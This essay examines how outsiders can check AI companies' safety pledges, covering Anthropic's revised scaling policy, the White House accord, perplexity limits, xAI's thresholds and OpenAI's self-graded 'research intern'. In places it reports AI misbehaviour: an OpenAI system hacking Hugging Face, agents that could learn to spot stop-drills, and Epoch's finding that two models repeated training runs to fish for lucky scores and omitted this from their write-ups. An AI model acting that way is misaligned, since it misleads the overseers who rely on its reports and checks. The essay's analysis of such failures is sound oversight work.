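His claim that Anthropic has no gate before release is a little too strong. Its Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger rivals already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve the risk report. All of them can refuse, but the policy no longer sets a fixed level of safety below which they must refuse.

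Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They considered three things Anthropic could have done with a promise it might not be willing to keep. It could have kept its word and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but that would have tempted it to argue its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and added other measures. They preferred the last option because they thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep a commitment it would not follow.

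They still thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds every company, since by its own reasoning no company can act alone. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports and roadmaps. They noted that Anthropic had kept every protection already in place but had weakened its commitment to future ones, including security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models. That standard is now only a recommendation for the industry.

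Their verdict on the pause itself seems right, since a promise that few informed people believed did little to reassure them. But it doesn't fully answer Mowshowitz, because Anthropic could have dropped the promise to stop while keeping a defined standard of protection and a duty to announce publicly when it fell below that standard. Anthropic has kept part of this, since it says its risk reports will discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. But those recommendations now consist largely of arguments that a company should be able to make, so outsiders will find it harder to spot a shortfall.

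### Promises that depend on rivals

If a company won't pause because it fears that its rivals will carry on, an obvious remedy is for all of them to promise to pause together. An example with invented numbers shows when that could work. Two companies each choose whether to pause, and the table gives the value of each outcome to the first company.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
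| **First company pauses** | 5 | 0 |
| **First company continues** | 4 | 2 |

This company would prefer to pause if its rival does, since pausing would then be worth 5 and continuing 4. It would continue only out of fear that its rival won't pause. If it thinks its rival will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 5q on average and continuing is worth 4q + 2(1 − q), so pausing is better when q is above two-thirds. A shared promise can help if it makes each company confident enough that the other will pause.

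That confidence is harder to reach when there are more rivals. Suppose the company gets its payoff of 5 only if all five rivals pause, and each independently has a 90% chance of pausing. The chance that all five pause is 59%, so the company continues, even though each rival is probably trustworthy.

Now suppose the company could gain 6, not 4, by continuing while its rival paused, perhaps because it would take the rival's customers. It will then continue even if it is certain the rival will pause. A shared promise doesn't help unless breaking it carries a penalty. If the rival is certain to pause, that penalty must exceed 1, the difference between 6 and 5.

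Companies naturally say that only fear of their competitors keeps them from committing to such tests. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that is true.

An appendix to version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP sets out three situations in which its commitments depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such arguments. It will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, again delaying if necessary. The third applies at any level of capability. If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar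 or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

Because the second situation requires "all" competitors at the frontier to be careful, one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from that promise. Mowshowitz noticed that the appendix leaves out the case he considered most likely, in which a strong competitor has worse protections and Anthropic has no significant lead over it. He assumed that Anthropic would then go ahead. Anthropic calls these commitments "high-level and limited" and expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

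Williams and Freund valued the promise to copy better protections, which they thought could encourage companies to compete on safety. The condition about cost limits this effect. A cheap improvement, such as a better filter, could still spread quickly between companies. But a company with less money or different computer systems could avoid copying an expensive one, such as defending models against theft by a foreign government, by saying that its costs would be higher.

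Clauses like these can also weaken safeguards. If one company lapses, OpenAI's clause about rivals could let OpenAI relax its safeguards, which would then lower the standard Anthropic has to match. Neither clause requires a company to become less careful, and OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival that lapsed. But when each company's promise depends on how the others behave, the least careful developer has too much influence.

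### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is the most prominent attempt so far to get rival American companies to make the same promises. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

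Duball reports that, besides the audits and the board committee, the companies agreed to adopt controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems.

The signatories had a recent reason to care about how much power oversight staff have. An OpenAI system had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that months earlier OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about its models' cybersecurity. A rule that gives such employees real authority could matter more than another set of tests.

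Outsiders can check some of the December pledges that Stan reported much more easily than others.

| Pledge | What outsiders could check | How a company could keep the pledge without becoming much safer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Whether the company says it has one | Give the team few people or little authority |
| External auditor | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it | Let the audit run on without a finishing date |
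| Timeline for technical controls | Whether the company has announced one | Choose distant dates |
| Minimum internal standards | Little, unless the company publishes them | Set standards that it already meets |
| Board committee's review | Whether the committee has met, if the company reports it | Hold no meeting, since it promised only to "aim" for one |

The pledge to hire an auditor is the most promising, because an auditor could later check the other pledges. In its appendix, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' protections only if it has strong evidence of what they are. It can't inspect a competitor's computers, but an audit could supply that evidence. Published audits of all six companies, done to a common standard, would give each company a better idea of whether the others were being careful, which would raise q in the example above.

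The commitments would do less to curb temptation, because nothing enforces them. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could catch people who use AI for harm, but he was not referring to signatories that skip their audits. The remaining penalty is embarrassment, and a company that accuses a rival of breaking the accord invites the same scrutiny.

The terms Duball describes also don't include a level of danger at which the companies would stop, so the accord doesn't replace the promise Anthropic withdrew. Companies do sometimes pause, as OpenAI did in August 2026. The accord has too few signatories to settle the worry about falling behind. No Chinese company has signed it, and neither have Microsoft and Amazon.

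Reactions depended on what people thought the alternative was. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself could reduce the harm. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start, and the December deadlines support that description.

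### The Dumfries House Principles

Many of the same companies helped with a much vaguer document published in the same week as the deadlines. King Charles III had gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises discussions of international affairs, developed principles with them in confidential talks and published ten on 4 December.

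The principles call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for humans always to remain in control, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). They also call on developers to address unintended consequences, including possible existential risks. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other principles concern fulfilling work, access to education and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens.

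The Dumfries House Principles on AI give outsiders no way to establish that a company has failed to meet them. "Transparent by design" could mean publishing every safety test or only a short summary, and a fair sharing of burdens could mean almost anything. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) names companies whose people took part, including Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it lists no signatories, so it doesn't show that any particular company has promised to follow the principles.

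The foundation meant the principles as values and limits against which people could judge their choices, not as regulation, and it hoped to build trust in AI. Vague principles can help people judge their choices, for instance by giving an employee respectable language for an objection. They are less suited to building trust, because a company can endorse them without committing itself to anything. When he welcomed the principles, Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, suggested that engineers would also have to put them into practice by settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and by testing and monitoring systems as they change.

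### Responsible Care

Rival chemical companies have been making joint promises for much longer. In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged public trust in the industry. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in the late 1980s with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes of practice, covering subjects such as pollution prevention and plant safety. For about the first decade, members largely reported their own progress.

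Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the US government's Toxics Release Inventory, which records the chemicals that individual plants release, to study roughly 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

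Members were dirtier than comparable non-members, but this alone doesn't count against the programme, since companies with bad records may have had the most reason to join. Members' rate of improvement is a better test. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that companies have difficulty regulating themselves without explicit penalties, because some will join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

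Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger revisited the question with more years of data in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted for companies having chosen whether to join. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to more than three years of that decline.

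One possible reason the safety programme made pollution worse is that membership protected companies from criticism and so gave them less reason to improve. The study's evidence for the effect is stronger than its evidence for the cause, and its result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't.

The same two researchers found a better result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care prevented about three a year for every 100 plants. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from air pollution falls on people outside the plant. Perhaps the programme worked where it taught companies to do something already in their interest. If so, the AI accord may do more to stop models from damaging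 their developers' own systems than to make a company delay a profitable release.

An important difference from early Responsible Care is that the accord's signatories have promised to hire outside auditors. These studies can't show whether auditors would have changed the result, because the chemical association began to require independent certification only after the years they covered. Six famous companies are also easier to watch than 1,500 mostly obscure ones.

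The researchers could use the reports of toxic releases that federal law required from plants above a certain size, whether or not their owners had joined Responsible Care. Without those figures, the industry could have gone on describing the programme as a success. Nobody studying the accord will have equivalent data. To learn whether the accord makes companies safer, researchers would need comparable records of dangerous incidents from the six signatories and from companies that stayed out.

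## Writing the test: the measure, the bar and the date

Researchers could judge Responsible Care because federal law already specified what every large plant must report. An AI company that publishes a safety goal usually chooses for itself what to measure, how good the result has to be and when to check. Any of these choices can make the goal impossible to fail, sometimes by accident.

### Beating the bug bounty

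One of the clearest measures on Anthropic's Roadmap concerned red-teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. The goal was "world-class internal red-teaming" by 1 January 2027. That phrase alone would have been useless as a test, but Anthropic defined it. Its internal red-teaming had to produce more substantial findings, in aggregate, than its bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways past its safeguards.

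In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the goal early. It had built an automated system to attack the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system worked on the same 8 questions, against the same 3 generations of classifiers, as the human participants in the bounties Anthropic ran between 20 April and 11 September. For each of the 24 combinations of question and classifier generation, Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission. The system won 23 and tied the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

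Luck is a poor explanation for this result. The 24 pairs aren't independent, because an attack that works on one generation of classifiers may also work on the next. But even if only the eight questions count, a system only as good as the best human would win all eight about once in 256 attempts. Anthropic could also have missed the goal, since the humans might have won.

A system could win this comparison and still miss most of the holes that people found. For example, people might find ten different ways past a filter while the system finds only one, which works better than any of theirs. A defender needs to know about all of them. Anthropic judged that its system's findings were more substantial overall, but it did not publish the scoring method, the margins or a count of the different attacks each side discovered. It also did not say whether the system had advantages over the participants,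 such as more attempts or inside knowledge of the classifiers. It plans to publish more detail. The contest covered only biological weapons, although the goal's title refers to red-teaming in general.

Anthropic also runs the bug bounty that it has to beat. A company that wanted to pass easily could offer small prizes or invite few people. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but a standard of "better than our bug bounty" is only as demanding as the bounty itself. Some of the world's best attackers work for governments and are unlikely to enter one.

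Another gap is that the goal measured how well Anthropic finds weaknesses, while the public cares about how many are left. A company could meet the goal without fixing any of them. Measuring how long the same system takes to get past the classifiers after each round of fixes would help fill that gap.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

The red-teaming goal measured one part of one company's defences. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure for the whole industry, a score called perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Developers would promise not to go beyond common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor their models.

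A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen before. Suppose a model gives the correct next token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 at three successive points in a passage. The product of these is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The model's perplexity is the inverse of 1/4, which is 4, meaning that it was as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely options. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

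Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. In base 2, a model with a perplexity of 4 has a loss of 2, and a model with a perplexity of 2 has a loss of 1. Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These scores must be losses, because perplexity can't be lower than 1, even for a perfect predictor.

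The measure is attractive because it produces a number. An average over a fixed text is harder to argue about than the strength of a company's safety evidence, which the company can debate for months. The score also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Publishing the score put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since competitors now have a clearer idea of its progress.

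Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December and published his company's scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it alone as a limit. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and that a limit on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning. Loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for good results, for example in coding or science problems.

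Kaplan's best evidence came from OpenAI's own models, as Faisal reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). The capability scores below are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
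| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their losses were nearly identical, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

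Such a limit could have constrained nobody for years. Mowshowitz noticed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. He added that pretraining has improved a great deal since then, so a limit today would probably become binding sooner.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The pattern depends on how people behave, and using it for control gives them a reason to behave differently. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to almost any target, and usually state it as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

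Loss was a useful guide to progress partly because companies had no reason to make a capable model look bad at predicting text. A limit would give them a reason. They could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems because a model may find ways to earn rewards that its developers never intended. Kaplan warned that companies might train smaller models to predict text and then train them harder with reinforcement learning. The limit could then make models less safe without making them much less capable.

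A company could also worsen its model's perplexity score directly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

Anyone would notice that trick, but they might miss a milder version. Suppose the developer of the model with a perplexity of 4 trains it to give one correct token in every hundred a probability of only one in a million. Each of those tokens then has a loss of about 20 instead of 2. The average loss rises to about 2.18 and the perplexity to about 4.5. If the affected tokens are rare names or odd punctuation, customers may not notice.

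Honest companies can also publish scores that outsiders can't compare, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 12 bits. One divides the passage into six tokens, for a loss of 2 bits each and a perplexity of 4. The other divides it into three, for a loss of 4 bits each and a perplexity of 16. Measuring the loss per character would solve this problem, but companies also use different test texts. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts, but that defining gaming would be harder, since a company might have a legitimate reason to change its tokens or training method.

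They support the proposal anyway, if a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They expect that auditors who could read the training code and data would catch the worst abuses, and that companies could improve the standard over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while staying under the limit. If the limit later rose, or one company broke it, those unused discoveries could produce a sudden jump in capability.

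Pachocki had already listed the difficulty of comparing companies and the neglect of later training among the weaknesses of his own proposal. Kaplan suggested three measures instead: a general capability score, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies could game these too, for instance by putting little effort into testing a model so that it scores badly. But a trick that lowers one score may leave the others unchanged, and Kaplan also wants auditors inside companies to verify the scores. His approach seems better than relying on perplexity alone.

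Neither version is a complete criterion yet. OpenAI's leaders endorsed perplexity as a shared measure a week after Pachocki's essay, but they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

### A bar the company has already cleared

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX, did publish numbers. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set two limits on models it would release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries, meaning requests for dangerous help that it ought to refuse. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

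MASK asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else. A model that lies in 49% of these situations would not lie in 49% of ordinary conversations. Even so, a limit of one-half is very generous. xAI reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4 and, in November 2025, 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. The newer model was more dishonest by xAI's own measure but still within the limit.

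How much protection the other limit gives depends on how persistent an attacker is, although it sounds stricter. If each attempt to extract an answer has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and some questions may never work however often they are asked. But a 5% failure rate that would be tolerable in a spam filter could be far too high in a safeguard against giving out instructions for making a weapon.

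In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticized xAI for setting a lax limit on dishonesty and for using MASK as its main test for the danger of losing control of an AI. A model planning to escape human control might do well on MASK.

xAI deserves some credit for stating limits that outsiders could criticise. Few companies have published a figure for dishonesty at all, and a critic can't call a limit too lax if it doesn't exist. Companies could make such criticism easier by printing the current value beside every bar. "Below 50%, from 43% today" would have told readers immediately that xAI was leaving itself room to get worse.

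Executive pay offers broader evidence of what happens when a company has a lot of control over its own bar. Many large American companies base part of their executives' bonuses on environmental and social targets, such as cutting emissions or improving workplace safety. *ESG Overperformance?* (2024), by Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett, compares how often executives at these companies met those targets and their financial ones. Only about 2% of the companies missed all their environmental and social targets, while about 22% missed all their financial targets.

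Easy targets are an obvious explanation. Another is that executives have more control over some social targets than over earnings. A recession can ruin a company's profits without stopping it from running a safety course. Boards also formally set these targets, although executives usually have some influence over them. The study therefore doesn't prove that executives chose targets they knew they would hit.

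AI safety goals are probably more like the environmental and social targets than the financial ones. Companies choose them freely and often describe them in words rather than numbers, and there is no long public record showing what a normal result looks like. If a company announces that it has met all its safety goals, outsiders should hesitate to be impressed until they know how often companies miss such goals.

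### Wording that decides the result

For its largest security goal, due by 1 July 2027, Anthropic has a list of key security improvements and "will aim to achieve a strong majority of them". The goal doesn't include a number, and Anthropic has not published the list. It redacts parts of the Roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, which is a good reason because a list of missing protections would help a thief. But outsiders don't know how many improvements are on the list or how many Anthropic must complete.

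Suppose the list has 40 items and Anthropic finishes 28, or 70%. Some people would call that a strong majority, while others would expect 80% or 90%. Anthropic could also raise the percentage by adding easy items to the list or dropping hard ones. A commitment to "aim" for a result is also weak, because a company can keep it by trying, even if it fails.

Counting items also fits badly with Anthropic's explanation of the goal, which is that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". If Anthropic completes 36 of 40 improvements, an attacker may need only one of the four it missed. A better goal would name a few essential items, require Anthropic to finish all of them, and set a percentage for the rest.

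Anthropic could make the goal checkable without revealing the list. It could publish the number of items, the number it must complete, and a cryptographic hash of the document. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if any word of the text changes. In July 2027 an auditor could confirm that Anthropic was still using the original list and count the finished items. Until then the goal can still push Anthropic to complete the work, because full-time staff and the board have the unredacted version.

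The policy goal on the pace of AI development has the opposite fault. It is easy to check but hard to fail, because Anthropic can publish an explanation instead of a proposal. That option is defensible, since Anthropic might conclude that every proposal it considered would do harm, and a stricter goal would then force it to publish a bad one.

British companies have long worked under a similar rule, "comply or explain", which lets them depart from a code of good governance if they give their reasons. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), by Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud, found that companies often gave standard, uninformative explanations. Anthropic could guard against this by promising to list in any explanation the options it considered and its main objection to each.

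### Dates that come too late or never come

A precise deadline can still be too late. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. It expects to have met most of its Roadmap goals by then, but the examples it gives of those goals don't include the "strong majority" security goal, which isn't due until July. If its systems do become that capable in early 2027, Anthropic could meet the security goal on time but lack some of the protections for months when it needs them most.

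Other dates depend on an event that nobody has defined. Pachocki's limits would last until developers' ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone" (quoted by Larsen and colleagues). Without knowing the milestone, outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had lifted its limit too early. Outsiders may also be unable to see the event happen. Anthropic plans to update the public version of Claude's constitution within 90 days of "relevant" deployments of models trained on a new one, but some of those deployments are internal, and outsiders won't know when the 90 days begin for those.

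A less obvious weakness of deadlines is that they let a company choose when to test. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of passing a noisy test each time, and the company may run it once a month for six months and stop when the system passes. If the results are independent, the chance of passing at least once is 74%. "Pass by 30 June" is therefore a much easier goal than "pass on 30 June". A company that prefers a deadline can address this by reporting every attempt, including failures.

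### A vague aim rewritten as a test

One of the Dumfries House Principles is that humans should always remain in control of AI. The table gives an example of a test for one part of that aim. The figures are invented, and no company has adopted the test.

| Part | Illustrative test |
|---|---|
| Measure | The number of surprise drills in which the staff on duty stop every AI agent in a chosen group within ten minutes |
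| Bar | At least 58 successes in 60 drills |
| Date or trigger | Drills from 1 April to 30 June 2027, with results published by 31 July |
| Judge | An outside auditor, who chooses the times and the agents and publishes the results without needing the company's approval |
| What follows a failure | From 1 August, no agent may work for more than an hour without a person's permission until the company passes another 60 drills |
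| Changing the text | The company must give 60 days' public notice, keep the old version online and change nothing after the first drill |

The number of drills matters as much as the bar. A company whose staff can stop the agents 99% of the time would have about a 98% chance of passing this test, while one whose staff can stop them only 90% of the time would have about a 5% chance. With only ten drills and a bar of nine successes, the weaker company would have a 74% chance of passing.

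The auditor chooses the agents because the company might otherwise pick a few that do simple work on one computer. The fixed three months and the ban on late changes prevent the company from stopping after a lucky run or raising the time limit to 20 minutes after seeing early results. The penalty would slow the company's work, which gives it a reason to prepare. The penalty also fits the failure, because if staff can't reliably stop agents, the company shouldn't leave them alone for long.

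Goodhart's law applies here too. The company could give its agents less to do between April and June, or train them to recognise a drill and behave well. The auditor could detect a lighter workload by comparing it with earlier months, but the training would be harder to detect. Stopping agents is also only one part of controlling them. The company would pass if an agent stopped promptly in all 60 drills, even if the agent had already copied data to another system or persuaded an employee to approve something harmful.

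## Deciding whether the test was passed

The auditor in that example can publish a failure without asking the company. In practice, an AI company usually decides whether it has met its own goal, and outsiders can only compare its verdict with what it has published. Occasionally a company lets auditors examine its internal records, and these auditors can find things that other outsiders can't, but they depend on the company for access.

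### OpenAI grades its research intern

OpenAI's research intern is a good example of self-grading because the company announced the goal more than ten months before declaring success, and then published its evidence.

Altman didn't define an intern when he announced the goal. On the October 2025 livestream, he called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He seems to have expected to define his terms later. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying that the goal for the full researcher, due in 2028, was to build one and "define what that means".

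OpenAI declared success on 6 September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defined an intern as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Completing well-defined tasks under "human direction" is easier than forming hypotheses and working with limited supervision, as the tool Pachocki had described would do. A researcher who hands over a well-defined task has already done much of the thinking, and "human direction" could mean a single instruction or constant correction.

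At least part of OpenAI's definition predates its results, though. In March, six months before the deadline, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. But even the September definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set and defined the goal, measured its own progress and published the result, and that most of its evidence was about spending. The table compares the main evidence with OpenAI's definition.

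| OpenAI's evidence | Does it show that agents can do an intern's work? |
|---|---|
| By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work | No, because an agent that fails all day counts as much as one that succeeds |
| The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices | Indirectly, since researchers would probably use useless agents less |
| Experiments per researcher reached a record in August | Weakly, since OpenAI's computing power had also grown |
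| Researchers asked colleagues for less technical support | Partly, for troubleshooting |
| Success rates generally rose between January and July, for tasks of several lengths | Yes, more directly than anything else |
| People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | Yes, because it shows how much direction the agents needed |

The Rundown AI, a technology newsletter, also pointed out that OpenAI counts people in supporting roles as "researchers". The running time therefore covers more than research in the usual sense.

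The success rates are also hard to interpret because OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the results and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 30 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

The interventions are consistent with OpenAI's claim, because an intern under human direction is allowed some help. The definition sets no limit on help, however, so OpenAI could have met it with a weaker system by supervising that system more closely. The claim is plausible, since OpenAI's researchers evidently give agents a lot of work. But it is hard to think of a realistic result that would have forced OpenAI to announce a failure. Anthropic also graded its own red-teaming contest, but it had said in advance what its system had to beat.

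One large advantage of self-grading is that the company can measure things outsiders can't. Only OpenAI could have counted how often its researchers stepped in to help an agent, and it published that figure even though it made the agents look less independent.

### The November figures

OpenAI published better evidence on 18 November. It estimated how often agents finished a task without human intervention, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

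On these figures, the verdict depends heavily on the threshold. OpenAI would have missed a target of agents completing half of all four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, but it would have reached a target of one third by October, though perhaps not by the September deadline.

Neither range reaches the "few days" in OpenAI's definition. If a three-day task consisted of three independent one-day tasks, each with a 35% chance of success, an agent working alone would finish about 4% of such three-day tasks. A researcher who corrected the agent every evening could get a much better result, which would also count under OpenAI's definition.

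OpenAI warned that part of the improvement might come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. This could matter a lot because success varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. If researchers delegated only those two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 20% to 50% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from about 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

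In interviews, OpenAI staff gave mixed assessments of the company's agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce important insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

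Companies' self-assessments are hard to compare. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and The Rundown AI noted that some of the ratings came from Claude itself. A reader can't tell from 26% and 46% which company's agents are better. OpenAI has proposed that all AI developers publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI research, but these would be of limited use for comparison unless companies also agreed on how to measure them.

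### Tests by outside researchers

Outsiders can run their own tests on models that companies have released. The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method comparable to one in a recent paper by human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported the results in October.

Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Neither model had seen the paper. Each had to devise a method, code it, run experiments and decide what to try next. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. Epoch lowered the figure to 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and removing gains the rules didn't allow.

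Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, so that even a useless method would eventually get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

Kirgis and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Their agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

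Neither study shows that OpenAI failed to build its intern. Both measured whether AI can carry out open-ended research, whereas OpenAI promised help with well-defined tasks under human direction. They are better evidence of how far AI still had to go to reach OpenAI's 2028 goal. Epoch also tested some newer models that probably knew the human method from their training, and even they didn't fully match it. That suggests agents struggled both to find ideas and to carry them out.

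The misleading write-ups matter more for the intern goal. If agents oversell their work, a company that asks another AI agent whether they succeeded needs to check that agent's answers carefully. OpenAI sensibly counted only tasks for which it could find a true outcome, but outsiders can't check how well this precaution worked.

In November Epoch ran a test closer to ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though an intern might not meet it either. Because Epoch's tasks aren't OpenAI's, a result like this can make OpenAI's claim more or less believable but can't settle it.

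### Scoring companies from their public documents

Many promises concern a company's conduct rather than its models' capabilities. Outsiders can judge these promises only if the company leaves some public evidence of what it did.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed whether companies had kept the 2023 commitments. Apple had become the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For each indicator, they searched for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

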